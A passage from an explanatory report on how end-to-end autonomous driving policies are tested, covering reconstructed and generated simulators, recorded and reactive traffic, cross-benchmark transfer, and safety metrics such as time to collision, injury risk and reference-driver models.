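Recordings may be most useful for comparing versions of one design. The Bosch researchers cite a 2025 study by Waymo in which closed-loop failures fell predictably with open-loop error as networks in a single family grew, but the relationship did not hold between families. A developer can therefore use recordings to discard weak versions of a policy before running closed-loop tests. The DiffusionDriveV2 result is a reason to still run those tests on the remaining versions, particularly when the open-loop score was also the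 training reward.

NAVSIM's developers recommend using a closed-loop simulator such as CARLA alongside their benchmark. Some teams now choose a simulator with more realistic images than CARLA's. In October 2026, *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* reported results on both NAVSIM v2 and HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs its scenes from real camera images.

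## How realistic can the simulated scene and its traffic be?

In a closed-loop test, the ego vehicle soon leaves any recorded path, so the simulator has to generate new camera images. CARLA renders them from hand-made 3D models, and they look like scenes from a game. Neural reconstruction can produce more realistic images while the policy drives. NAVSIM v2 also uses neural reconstruction, but to prepare synthetic views in advance. Making the other road users behave realistically is a separate problem.

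### Rebuilding a street from recordings

A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a neural network fitted to a single scene. For any point in space and any viewing direction, it outputs a colour and a density, which is high inside solid objects and close to zero in empty air. To render a pixel, the software follows a line of sight from the camera, queries the network at points along it, and blends the colours from front to back:

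pixel colour = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + …

wᵢ = αᵢ × (1 − α₁) × (1 − α₂) × … × (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

The i-th point has colour cᵢ and blocks a share αᵢ of the light, which depends on the point's density. Suppose a line of sight passes through the edge of a hedge, which blocks 60% of the light, and ends at a white wall. The hedge supplies 60% of the pixel's colour and the wall supplies 40%.

To fit the network, the software renders the scene from the real cameras' positions, compares the results with the photographs, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. After many thousands of rounds, the network reproduces the photographs closely. The software can then render the scene from positions where there was no camera.

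Gaussian splatting replaces the network with millions of soft, partly transparent blobs. Fitting adjusts the position, size, orientation, colour and opacity of each blob. To render an image, the software projects the blobs onto it, sorts them by distance and blends them with the same formula. This is much faster than querying a network many times per pixel, which matters when a test needs several camera images at every step. Developers usually model vehicles separately from the background, so the simulator can move them, remove them or add new ones.

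### Why the images get worse off the recorded path

The software fits the simulated scene only to the recorded views. If a car drove down a street once, its cameras may not have recorded the pavement behind a parked van, in which case the software has no data for that area.

The software can also place surfaces that the cameras did see at the wrong distance, and the error may be invisible from the recorded path. Suppose it places a road sign 22 metres ahead when the sign was really 20 metres ahead, and the camera image is 1,600 pixels wide with a 70-degree field of view. The sign appears about half a pixel out of place if the virtual camera moves 10 centimetres to the side of the recorded path, and about 10 pixels out of place if it moves 2 metres.

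Reconstructions are faithful only near the recorded path, so the images are least reliable when a policy has gone badly off course, which is when they matter most for a safety test. AlpaSim, a simulator from NVIDIA, fails any car that strays 4 metres or more from the route. *ARGUS* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) connects this limit with the loss of fidelity away from the recorded path.

### Staged collisions in real streets

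NeuroNCAP, which Ljungbergh and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses reconstructed scenes for crash tests modelled on those of Euro NCAP, the European consumer safety programme. The simulator puts the ego vehicle on a collision course with another vehicle, which may be stopped in the lane, oncoming or crossing. A policy gets full marks for avoiding the collision and partial marks for reducing the impact speed. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *LaWanle* that UniAD collided in 89% of runs and VAD in 93%.

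HUGSIM covers more kinds of driving. It uses Gaussian splatting to rebuild scenes from four public datasets, and has 436 scenarios in four difficulty tiers, from easy to extreme. Its main metric, the HD-Score, multiplies route completion by the results of checks similar to those in the PDM score.

HUGSIM adds scripted vehicles to 81% of its scenarios, and in a quarter of all scenarios one of them steers towards the ego vehicle to hit it. When Gao and colleagues replayed the original human drives, the HD-Score was 0.88 without the added vehicles and 0.15 with them, because a replayed drive cannot react to vehicles that were absent from the original. The score therefore depends heavily on how a policy reacts to the added vehicles.

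Some simulated vehicles try to cause a crash, which few real drivers do, and a policy can score well against them for the wrong reason. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of DrivoR, an end-to-end policy. In the extreme tier, the version trained by imitation scored 32.5 and the paper's own, more cautious version scored 21.6. The imitation version tended to drive fast and outran its attackers, while the cautious one gave way and often got stuck. Over the whole benchmark, the imitation version's average collision speed was 5.27 metres per second, compared with 1.95 for the cautious version.

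### AlpaSim and its 2026 challenge

AlpaSim is open source, and *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* counts more than 900 public reconstructed scenes for it. In the challenge's main track, other road users replay their recorded movements. A drive scores zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road or strays too far from the route. Otherwise the score depends only on progress:

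score = p / 0.8, up to a maximum of 1

Here, p is the distance the car covers as a share of the distance the human driver covered. A car that gets 60% as far as the human therefore scores 0.75, and one that gets 80% as far receives full marks.

NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) describes a competition that opened in June 2026. It has two tracks, one based on nuPlan and a larger one, PAI-AV, with scenes from nine countries. The organisers run each team's software on scenes the teams cannot see. Each team gets three official attempts a month, compared with 20 on CARLA. The ranking uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together.

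The organisers had to correct the test during the competition. In some scenes, even a car that followed the human driver's path could break a rule. On the nuPlan track, the off-road check was missing at first. Another fault caused cars to fail for leaving the route corridor when they had stayed inside it. The organisers fixed this in October and rescored the existing entries.

### High on NAVSIM, low on AlpaSim

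*Lao Siji*, the November 2026 paper on adapting openpilot, compares several policies on 433 AlpaSim scenes and three other benchmarks. One of those three benchmarks, Odyssey, tests policies on long routes through reconstructed scenes. The adapted policy, also called Lao Siji, ranked third in the challenge.

| Policy | NAVSIM (PDM score) | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey | Trained on AlpaSim-type scenes |
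|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 | No |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 | No |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 | No |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 | Yes |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 | Yes |
| openpilot, unmodified | 82.0 | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 | No |

DrivoR has the best NAVSIM score but ranks fourth on AlpaSim, where it fails half of the scenes outright. The two policies with the best AlpaSim scores rank fourth and fifth on NAVSIM.

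Part of this reversal comes from training. Lao Siji was trained in 719 other scenes from the same dataset. KE:SAI reports that the 1,800 hours of driving used for py123d_garage include about seven hours of AlpaSim's training scenes and 1,650 hours of the recordings from which such scenes are made. The challenge allows this, and other teams have trained in similar ways. *AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that combined imitation with reinforcement learning in a simulator, and *AlpaGym* is a public tool for training policies inside AlpaSim.

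py123d_garage and Lao Siji lose their advantage over WA-JEPA on HUGSIM, where neither was trained. A low AlpaSim score can therefore mean that a policy drives badly, or that it was not trained with AlpaSim's cameras, images and controller. According to *Lao Siji*, the results of policies not trained in AlpaSim reflect this lack of training as much as how well the policies drive.

A policy's score also depends on the set-up around it. DrivoR scored 50.4 out of 100 on AlpaSim when Yin and colleagues used whichever of the simulator's two controllers suited it better, compared with 34.9 in *Lao Siji*. The choice of scenes may explain some of that difference, but py123d_garage scored almost the same in both papers.

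Lao Siji's lead over py123d_garage comes mostly from software that adjusts its plan before the controller receives it. This software limits the car's speed according to the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead. When the researchers passed the raw plans straight to the controller, Lao Siji scored 0.785 and py123d_garage 0.774, which is too close to show which is better. Without this limit, Lao Siji ran into something in front of it in 76 scenes, up from 15. The researchers had also used the 433 scenes to choose their training method and settings, so the score of 0.907 is probably somewhat too high.

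### A driver-assistance model without a route

Openpilot, which drivers use on real roads, scored 0.377 in AlpaSim. The score is not clear evidence against the test, because the two tasks differ. On real roads, openpilot keeps the car in its lane and follows the vehicle ahead, while a person supervises and handles the junctions. In AlpaSim, it has to drive a complete route, and its model has no input for one. Of its 247 failures, 132 involved leaving the road or the route.

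The researchers added a route input and trained the model on recorded human driving, without any practice in the simulator. With the same software adjusting its plans, the model's score rose from 0.377 to 0.766. Closed-loop training then added 0.142. Most of the improvement therefore came from the route input and the training on recorded driving, which prepared the model for a task it had not been built to do.

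The researchers left openpilot's image-processing network unchanged during this training. That network had been trained on images from real cameras, but it extracted enough from the reconstructed images for the finished policy to complete most routes. The reconstructed images must therefore preserve much of the information that the network uses, at least near the recorded path.

### Simple turns

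Gao and colleagues tested six published policies on 90-degree turns at junctions, where small steering errors matter. They collected 269 turns from AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey. The policies passed 36% on average, and the best result was 68%. The four policies with NAVSIM scores had succeeded in 86–95% of cases in an open-loop test of turns from NAVSIM, even though that test had a stricter pass rule.

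Gao and colleagues found that rendering faults did not account for the failures. In 71 failed turns, they also rotated the policies' plans slightly to cancel the car's heading error, which rescued 36 of the turns. Rotating the plans by the same angle in a random direction rescued only three. Many of the failures therefore came from small steering errors that the policies did not correct.

Policies usually did best on a benchmark that their developers had used. WA-JEPA passed 68% of the turns on HUGSIM and 9% on AlpaSim, while Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA's own policy, passed 66% on AlpaSim and 28% on Odyssey. The five policies whose developers had used one of the benchmarks, including one that Gao and colleagues trained, passed an average of 64% of turns on that benchmark and 36% on the others.

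The simulated roads are also imperfect. The recorded human drives passed every AlpaSim turn, but on Odyssey the software flagged the human as leaving the road in 11% of turns. Some of those drivers may have clipped a kerb, but errors in the simulated road edges probably caused some of the other flags.

### Scenes that a model invents

Developers train a *world model* on large amounts of video to generate what a camera would see next, given the previous images and the car's movements. Because it generates images rather than rebuilding one particular street, it can fill in areas that no camera recorded and create situations that never happened.

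Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model in February. It adapts Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind that generates video in real time. Genie 3 produces 24 frames per second and stays consistent for minutes, according to NeurIPS's conference talk summary, *Genie 3*.

Waymo's engineers can control the simulation in three ways. They can change how the ego vehicle drives, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. They can rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users. They can describe a change in words, such as snow on the Golden Gate Bridge or an elephant in the street. The model generates lidar data as well as camera images, and can convert ordinary dashcam footage into a scene as Waymo's sensors would record it.

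Waymo argues that scenes made with Gaussian splatting stop looking realistic when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one, while the world model's scenes stay realistic. In its announcement, Waymo supports this with example videos but no measurements. It does not report how often its software makes the same decision in a generated scene as in the real event, or how accurate the generated lidar distances are.

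These measurements matter because a world model's mistakes are harder to spot than a reconstruction's. When a reconstruction lacks data, the image usually smears or breaks up. A world model may instead draw a sharp, convincing side street that does not exist, or give a pedestrian a plausible but wrong speed. Engineers can check a world model on ordinary scenes by comparing its output with recordings, but they have far fewer recordings of the rare events that make such a model useful.

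### Road users that repeat a recording

A benchmark can have realistic images but unrealistic traffic. *DriveE2E* takes the opposite approach from the reconstructed benchmarks by putting recorded traffic in a hand-built scene. Its developers collected 100 hours of video at 15 intersections in Beijing, using raised cameras to capture road users that would be hidden from a car. They extracted the road users' movements, selected 800 scenarios, and modelled each intersection in CARLA from maps, satellite pictures and street photographs. The images still look computer-generated, but they do not get worse when the car leaves the recorded path.

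DriveE2E uses log replay because its developers thought that simulating the reactions of so many road users would take too much computing, and that current reactive agents can behave erratically at busy intersections.

Log replay can cause a rear-end collision within seconds because the other cars repeat their recorded movements regardless of what the policy does. Suppose a human driver was travelling at 50 km/h with another car 15 metres behind at the same speed. If a policy takes over and drives at 40 km/h because the road is wet, the car behind closes the gap at 2.8 metres per second and hits the ego vehicle after about 5.4 seconds.

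*V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues, 2025) describes replayed cars hitting the ego vehicle from behind as a common failure. Scenarios of a few seconds leave less time for such collisions, and a scoring rule can excuse the ego vehicle for them. But the collision still interrupts the drive, so a cautious policy can score worse than it deserves. In *Lao Siji*, making the car stop exactly where the human had stopped, and for the same length of time, brought no measurable gain. AlpaSim's scoring ignores traffic lights, and a car that sets off late gets hit by the replayed car behind it.

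### Road users that follow rules

The simplest reactive agent follows a formula. The Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber and colleagues published in 2000, sets a car's acceleration from its own speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + v × Δv / (2√(ab))

The car's speed is v, its preferred speed is v₀, the gap is s and the closing speed is Δv. The desired gap, s*, depends on a minimum distance s₀, a time gap T, the car's maximum acceleration a and a comfortable braking rate b.

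Suppose the follower in the previous example used this formula, with a preferred speed of 50 km/h, a minimum distance of 2 metres, a time gap of 1.5 seconds and a maximum acceleration of 1 metre per second squared. Its desired gap at 50 km/h would be 22.8 metres. Since it is only 15 metres behind, it would brake at about 2.3 metres per second squared even before the ego vehicle slowed down.

Such agents avoid the artificial rear-end collision, but they are too simple in other ways. They usually follow the centre of a lane or a fixed path and respond only to the vehicle ahead, so they don't swerve, hesitate or negotiate at a narrow gap. If they always brake for a car that cuts in, an aggressive driving policy may look safer in simulation than it would be among human drivers.

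Flaws in small details can also make simulated traffic unrealistic. In Waymax, Waymo's research simulator, the rule-based cars follow their recorded paths at adjusted speeds. Charraut and colleagues found that a car that reached the end of its recorded path kept driving straight, whatever the shape of the road. Parked cars counted as having reached the end, so they started driving too. The researchers left Waymax's rule-based cars out of their experiments and considered nuPlan's version more realistic because it plans paths from the road map.

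### Road users that learn from recordings

Developers can also train a network to move simulated road users the way real ones move. Waymo's Open Sim Agents Challenge compares such networks. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, each entry receives a map and one second of recorded movement, and produces 32 possible versions of the next eight seconds for every car, cyclist and pedestrian in the scene.

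Scoring is difficult because only one future really happened, so the benchmark uses the 32 simulated futures to estimate how probable the real one was. Suppose a real car was travelling at 9 metres per second after four seconds. The estimated probability is 75% if 24 of the 32 simulations had the car at around that speed, and about 6% if only two did.

The software makes this comparison for ten features. Four describe motion, such as speed and turning rate. Three describe interactions, including collisions and the distance to the nearest road user. The other three concern the map: leaving the road, the distance to the road's edge and, since 2025, running red lights. The realism score is a weighted average in which collisions have a larger weight than most features, according to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026).

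*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists a score of 0.7855 for SMART-R1, one of the leading entries. It scores 0.919 on map features and 0.811 on interactions, but only 0.494 on motion. Even a perfect simulator can score below 1, because the scores depend on how probable the simulator makes the recorded behavior. If half of all drivers turn left at a junction and half turn right, a perfect simulator gives the recorded choice a probability of only 50%.

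The leading entries mostly learn by imitation, so they are also prone to compounding error. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tested SMART, an imitation model trained on the whole Waymo motion dataset. When SMART controlled every road user, 6.1% of them collided within nine-second scenarios. Agents trained mainly by reinforcement learning collided in at most 1% of cases, yet SMART had the highest realism score, 0.755. A simulator with that many collisions would be unreliable for measuring how often a driving policy crashes.

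The official software also scores only some road users, so *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds a count of abnormal events among all moving road users.

A more basic limit is that the score compares the simulated traffic with recordings of what people did around one particular car. It cannot show whether the traffic would respond realistically to a policy that brakes for shadows or stops halfway through a junction. Yet the challenge requires the traffic model to work separately from the model that drives the automated vehicle, so that developers could later use it with a new driving policy.

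### Learning to drive among copies of itself

In *self-play*, one policy drives every car in the simulation and learns from rewards. As the policy improves, so does the traffic, and no one has to program the other drivers.

GigaFlow, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented in 2025, used this method for 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. Its policy, trained without human driving data, achieved the best results at the time on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. It received exact positions instead of camera images, so the results did not cover errors in perception.

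The copies may also develop shared habits that people don't have. Cornelisse and colleagues note that a policy rewarded only for arriving safely could learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. GigaFlow's developers prevented this with nine separately tuned reward terms. Cornelisse and colleagues used a simple reward plus a penalty for differing too much from a small model of human driving. With 30 minutes of human data, their policy caused collisions in 0.7% of scenarios with replayed human traffic, compared with 2.1% for plain self-play and 1.6% for SMART, which had learned from 52 days of data. The replayed traffic could not react, so the test measured how well each policy fitted in with people's recorded movements, not how people would respond to it.

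Rowe and colleagues extended self-play to policies that use cameras. Self-play takes so much practice that rendering realistic images would be too slow, so their simulator, Gigapixel, draws vehicles as plain boxes and lanes as strips. First, a small teacher policy learns by self-play from exact positions, over 25 billion steps. A larger student then drives all the vehicles using the simple images and learns to imitate the teacher through DAgger. Finally, the researchers retrain only the student's image-processing part, using pairs of real photographs and matching box drawings.

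The resulting version of DrivoR, which was never trained to match a human path, scored 38.5 on HUGSIM, compared with 35.7 for the version trained by imitation. A simpler version of the network gained more, rising from 20.7 to 33.2. But Gigapixel's plain boxes cannot represent debris, bad weather or unusual obstacles, so a policy doesn't encounter them during self-play there.

In Gigapixel, the teacher can know about road users that the student cannot see, the same problem that *LEAD* addressed in CARLA. Yin and colleagues avoided it with ARGUS, whose policy learned to drive from simple drawings of what its cameras would show. It practised for the equivalent of five million hours, then used 25 hours of reconstructed camera images to learn to recognise the same things in realistic pictures. The policy kept 95% of its AlpaSim score after the switch to realistic images, compared with 66% for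 a policy that had practised with exact positions. The practice world therefore had to limit the policy to what cameras can see, but it did not have to look real.

### What carries over to another test

Before the change to realistic images, Yin and colleagues also measured how much their policy had to adapt to log replay. After self-play alone, it scored 61.1 on AlpaSim. Further training, mostly in recorded traffic and with less than 1% as many steps, raised the score to 89.3. They attribute the earlier low score to replayed cars hitting a cautious ego vehicle from behind and to the lack of motorway speeds in self-play. Learning to handle motorways should help on a real road, but learning to keep ahead of cars that never brake for it might not, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the gain. The same training lowered the policy's score on HUGSIM from 75.7 to 71.2.

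Even planners that receive exact positions lose accuracy on unfamiliar recordings. Charraut and colleagues trained one policy on Waymo's dataset and another on nuPlan.

| Training data | Waymo scenarios completed without a failure | nuPlan scenarios completed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 97.3% | 87.7% |
| nuPlan | 76.8% | 95.3% |
| Both | 96.2% | 95.4% |

Training on both removed most of the loss, but this does not show how the policy would do on a third dataset.

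The finished ARGUS policy is a stronger example of transfer. It scored 53.6 on HUGSIM, which it had not seen in training, while the best imitation policy in the same comparison scored 36.1. That comparison left out WA-JEPA and Lao Siji, which both scored about 46 in the *Lao Siji* paper. A policy that does well in two separately built simulators is less likely to depend on a fault in one of them. But both simulators reconstruct their images from recordings, so they could share some faults. Yin and colleagues have not yet tested ARGUS with the cameras of a car on the road.

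## What should a benchmark measure if the aim is safety?

Even a perfectly realistic simulator only produces a record of a drive, and someone has to decide what to count in it. If the aim is safety, the place to start is harm: who gets hurt, how badly, how often and in which conditions. For any one scenario:

serious injuries per km = f × p × h

Here, f is how many times the scenario arises per kilometre, p is the chance that it ends in a collision, and h is the chance that the collision seriously injures someone. Adding up the results for every scenario in the operational design domain gives the car's overall injury rate.

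Driving benchmarks mostly measure how likely a system is to fail in a given situation. They rarely include how often that situation occurs, which has to come from data on real traffic, and they usually replace the severity of the harm with a fixed penalty. In CARLA's driving score, for example, hitting a pedestrian carries the same penalty at 10 km/h as at 50 km/h.

### Collisions, fault and injury

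A plain collision count gives the same weight to a scraped bumper and a dead cyclist. Recording impact speed helps distinguish them, because a car at 50 km/h has four times the kinetic energy of the same car at 25 km/h. But a speed that dents a car door can kill a pedestrian, so an estimate of injury risk must also account for who was hit and from which direction. With such an estimate, a car scores somewhat better if it brakes before a crash it cannot avoid.

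Collision counts also miss harm that somebody else prevented. If a cyclist escapes a car by swerving onto the pavement, the record shows no collision. The international standard ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), defines a hazardous scenario as one in which harm occurs unless something other than the automated driving system prevents it. Reactive agents can make such scenarios hard to spot, because no collision is recorded if a simulated cyclist always gets out of the way.

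Some benchmarks count only the collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault. This is reasonable in log replay, where the car behind cannot brake in response. But if the ego vehicle stops suddenly for a shadow and the driver behind runs into it, under a simple fault rule the driver behind is at fault, even though the needless stop caused the crash. A safety benchmark should therefore report all collisions as well as those that were the ego vehicle's fault.

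### Time to collision

Because collisions are rare, researchers also measure near misses. The usual metric is time to collision, the time until two road users would meet if both kept their present speed and direction:

time to collision = gap / closing speed

If a car travelling at 50 km/h is 20 metres behind another travelling at 30 km/h, the closing speed is 5.6 metres per second and the time to collision is 3.6 seconds. A benchmark typically records the lowest time to collision during a drive.

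Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, show why this is useful. They tested Autoware, open-source driving software that some commercial driverless taxis and buses use, against an oncoming car that swerved out of its lane to pass an obstacle. With Autoware driving at 30 km/h and the other car at 10 km/h, all nine runs avoided a collision. But the lowest time to collision in each run was between 0.01 and 0.17 seconds, so all were near misses.

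The same time to collision can mean very different levels of danger. Suppose a car is 1.5 seconds from a stationary obstacle and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. At 20 km/h, the obstacle is 8.3 metres away and the car can stop in 2.2 metres. At 100 km/h, the obstacle is 42 metres away and the car needs 55 metres to stop, so it will hit the obstacle at about 49 km/h even if it brakes immediately.

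Time to collision also does not detect tailgating. A car following 5 metres behind another at the same speed has a closing speed of zero, so its time to collision is infinite. If the car in front brakes at 6 metres per second squared, one second later the gap is 2 metres and the time to collision is a third of a second. A benchmark therefore needs to check following distance. UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping on motorways, sets a minimum gap of 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, or 26.7 metres, in the text published by the legal database Lexploria.

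### Rules, progress and comfort

Traffic violations are easy to count but only loosely related to harm. A car can run a red light at an empty junction without hurting anyone, and a car passing a group of children at the speed limit may still be going too fast to stop if one of them steps out.

A safety benchmark has to measure progress along the route, even though progress is not a measure of injury. Otherwise a parked car would rank first, because it hits nothing, runs no red lights and keeps its passengers comfortable. It would rank first even if it were parked in a live traffic lane, where it would be unsafe.

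If a benchmark adds points for progress to points for safety, a fast trip can offset a collision in the total score. The benchmark could instead require a minimum level of progress, such as completing 95% of routes in a reasonable time, and compare injury risk only among the policies that reach it.

Comfort is somewhat related to safety, since needless hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. But an emergency stop that saves a pedestrian is also uncomfortable, so it lowers a simple comfort score.

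### What an average can hide

Suppose a benchmark has ten scenarios and runs each one 100 times. Policy X collides in 5% of the runs of every scenario. Policy Y collides in 40% of the runs in which a pedestrian crosses an unlit road, and never in the other nine scenarios. The average collision rate is 5% for X and 4% for Y, so Y looks slightly safer.

Suppose the pedestrian scenario arises once per million kilometres and half of its collisions cause serious injury. The other nine scenarios each arise once per 100,000 kilometres, and 1% of their collisions cause serious injury. By the formula above, X seriously injures 7 people per 100 million kilometres and Y injures 20.

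Tran and colleagues found a case of such uneven performance. Besides Autoware, they tested six older end-to-end policies in CARLA, in situations where a careful driver could have avoided a crash by braking. A policy called LAV avoided the swerving car in all 18 runs, while the other five policies hit it in 89 of their 90 runs. But when an oncoming car made a U-turn across the road and LAV was in the lane next to the innermost one, LAV crashed in all six runs. TransFuser, which had hit the swerving car every time, avoided the U-turning car in five of six runs. LAV's overall collision rate of 20% does not show that it crashed every time in one situation.

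Benchmarks should therefore publish results for each scenario and highlight the worst ones. But if a scenario has only five routes, its results can reveal only a large weakness.

### SafeBench

Xu, Ding and colleagues tried to build a CARLA benchmark centred on safety in *SafeBench* (2022). They took eight situations from the US pre-crash typology, including an obstacle in the road, an unprotected left turn and another driver running a red light, and designed ten routes for each. Four programs then searched for dangerous versions of these situations. Two adjusted other road users' positions or paths to make the ego vehicle crash, and two built scenarios within set rules or physical constraints.

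The programs produced 3,140 scenarios. The researchers tested them on four policies trained by reinforcement learning and kept the 2,352 that made at least two of the policies crash. They scored each policy on ten metrics covering safety, ability to complete the route and driving manners, and combined the results in a weighted sum from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Ordinary scenarios | Dangerous scenarios |
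|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.833 | 0.497 |
| TD3 | 0.830 | 0.518 |
| PPO | 0.819 | 0.622 |
| DDPG | 0.603 | 0.498 |

The main result was the large drop in performance from ordinary to dangerous scenarios. Xu and colleagues also inferred a trade-off between performance in the two, because PPO did best in dangerous scenarios but third best in ordinary ones. The evidence for a trade-off is weak, since PPO was 0.014 behind the leader in ordinary scenarios and DDPG did badly in both.

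The separate metrics support several of the points above. PPO had the lowest collision rate but ran the most red lights and stop signs. SAC completed its routes fastest but crashed most often. PPO also had the best average score in dangerous scenarios, but it scored lowest of the four algorithms in two of the eight situations (changing lanes and passing other vehicles).

The policies collided in 60% to 83% of the dangerous scenarios, but these figures are weak evidence about safety on real roads because the researchers had chosen scenarios that made policies of this kind crash. The policies in the table also received only four numbers: the distance to the next route point, their speed, their turning rate and a signal for a vehicle ahead. They had no direct information about a cyclist approaching from the side. Other versions had a camera or an overhead map. Later benchmarks with staged attackers,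 such as NeuroNCAP and HUGSIM, test end-to-end policies on realistic camera images.

### Covering the operational design domain

A benchmark has good *coverage* if its scenarios represent the conditions in which the car is supposed to drive. A large number of scenarios does not ensure this. SafeBench has 2,352, but they all come from eight templates. To establish coverage, someone has to list the intended driving conditions and then show which tests correspond to each.

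ISO 34502 provides a procedure for testing a driving system against a safety target. *New International Standard Issued for the Scenario-Based Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022), an announcement from Japan's economy ministry (METI), explains the steps. Developers set the target, such as outperforming a competent driver. They choose ranges for the test conditions, such as the speeds of other vehicles, and look within those ranges for combinations that could lead to danger. After running the tests, they compare the results with the target. If the system misses it, they revise the system and start again.

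The standard grew out of Japanese work that divides driving into perceiving, deciding and controlling the vehicle, and examines what could disrupt each one. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) uses rain as an example. "Rain" is too vague for a test because raindrops disrupt perception by weakening sensor signals, while a wet road disrupts control by reducing tyre grip. Each effect needs its own scenarios.

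The framework describes scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as a car cutting in from the next lane. A logical scenario adds ranges, preferably based on recorded traffic, such as a gap of 5 to 50 metres and a speed difference of up to 40 km/h. A concrete scenario picks one value from each range and is ready to run.

The association argues that test mileage alone cannot guarantee coverage, because a fleet may never encounter an important condition however far it drives. Its own method produces a finite list of functional scenarios, which it checks against German, US and Japanese crash data. But each scenario still contains a vast number of concrete tests, so a developer can test every scenario on the list and still miss the combination of values that causes a crash. If four quantities in a cut-in can each take ten values, there are 10,000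 versions to test, and five more such quantities would make a billion.

ISO 34502 also applies only to limited-access highways, so following it does not show that a benchmark covers city streets. The Japanese framework added ordinary roads in 2023 and pedestrians in March 2026.

Both versions of the framework deliberately leave some things out. The association tests only for accidents that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It also excludes situations where danger is developing but not yet immediate, such as driving behind a lorry whose load looks likely to fall, because it holds that manufacturers should compete on anticipation. This exclusion matters because anticipation can prevent many crashes. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* reports that in simulated versions of real fatal crashes, the company's system prevented more than half of the potentially avoidable collisions without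 any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early to let another car turn.

### Dirty sensors, strange objects and blocked ambulances

Most public benchmarks give the policy clean, working sensors. On a real car, mud can cover a lens, low sun can overwhelm a camera, a heavy load in the boot can tilt every sensor upwards, and a bicycle rack can block a sensor's view. The Japanese framework includes all these problems. A benchmark could run each scenario with and without such a fault and measure how much the injury risk rises. It should also check whether the system detects that it can no longer drive safely, since the framework requires a system to detect when it is outside its operational design domain.

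Xu and colleagues tested perception separately, by changing the type, colour and angle of vehicles and the appearance of pedestrians. For cars that were easy to detect, one lidar-based detector's average precision fell from 87% to 61%. The average precision of a detector that also used a camera fell less, from 77% to 62%. These tests measured whether software could find an object in a fixed scene, so they did not show whether a car using it would have stopped.

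Unfamiliar objects are harder to include, because nobody can list everything that might fall off a lorry. But a benchmark can test whether a policy needs to recognise an object to avoid it. It could run the same scenario with a car, a sofa or an overturned boat in the same place on the road. If the policy stops for the car but hits the sofa, it has learned to avoid cars but not obstacles in general.

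A driverless car can harm people without crashing. If it freezes in a narrow street and holds up an ambulance for five minutes, it harms a patient several streets away who does not appear in the simulation. CARLA's penalty for not yielding to an emergency vehicle is the same whether the delay lasts ten seconds or ten minutes. ISO 34502 excludes traffic-flow efficiency as unrelated to safety, so a tester could easily overlook such a blockage. A benchmark should measure how many seconds the car adds to the ambulance's journey.

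### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

A collision in a test does not always mean that the policy drove badly. No driver can avoid a car that swerves across the road two metres ahead. To separate preventable crashes from unpreventable ones, testers put a *reference driver*, a computer model of a competent human driver, in the same situation as the automated system. The system has to do at least as well as the model.

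UN Regulation 157 requires systems to match a "competent and careful" human driver in certain situations and offers two models as guidance. One, from the Japanese manufacturers' association, responds to a car cutting in only by braking, never by steering. It does nothing while that car stays within 37.5 centimetres of the middle of its own lane. Once the car moves farther, the model takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking. It brakes only if the time to collision is below two seconds, and it takes another 0.6 seconds to reach its full deceleration of 7.6 metres per second squared.

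The other, called the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts whether the two cars' paths will cross. It brakes gently when a risk is developing and harder when a collision is close.

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) compared both models with real drivers. The researchers reconstructed 38 near-crashes involving US drivers whose cars carried cameras and radar. In each case, another car had cut in and the driver had braked in time. The researchers replaced the driver's braking with each model's response. With no response, 24 of the 38 near-crashes would have ended in a crash.

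The rule-based model crashed in three of those 24, all involving a fast cut-in, and typically braked half a second later than the person had. Its fixed delay of 1.15 seconds is part of the reason. In that time, a car drifting sideways at half a metre per second moves about 60 centimetres, but one moving at two metres per second travels 2.3 metres and is well into the lane. The Fuzzy Safety Model never crashed, but it typically braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the person had, and in five cases more than two seconds earlier.

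The comparison somewhat favours the human drivers, because the researchers studied only near-crashes, in which drivers by definition avoid a collision, and left out distracted drivers. But two thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was no more careful than average. A model meant to represent a careful driver should therefore be able to avoid the crashes that these drivers avoided.

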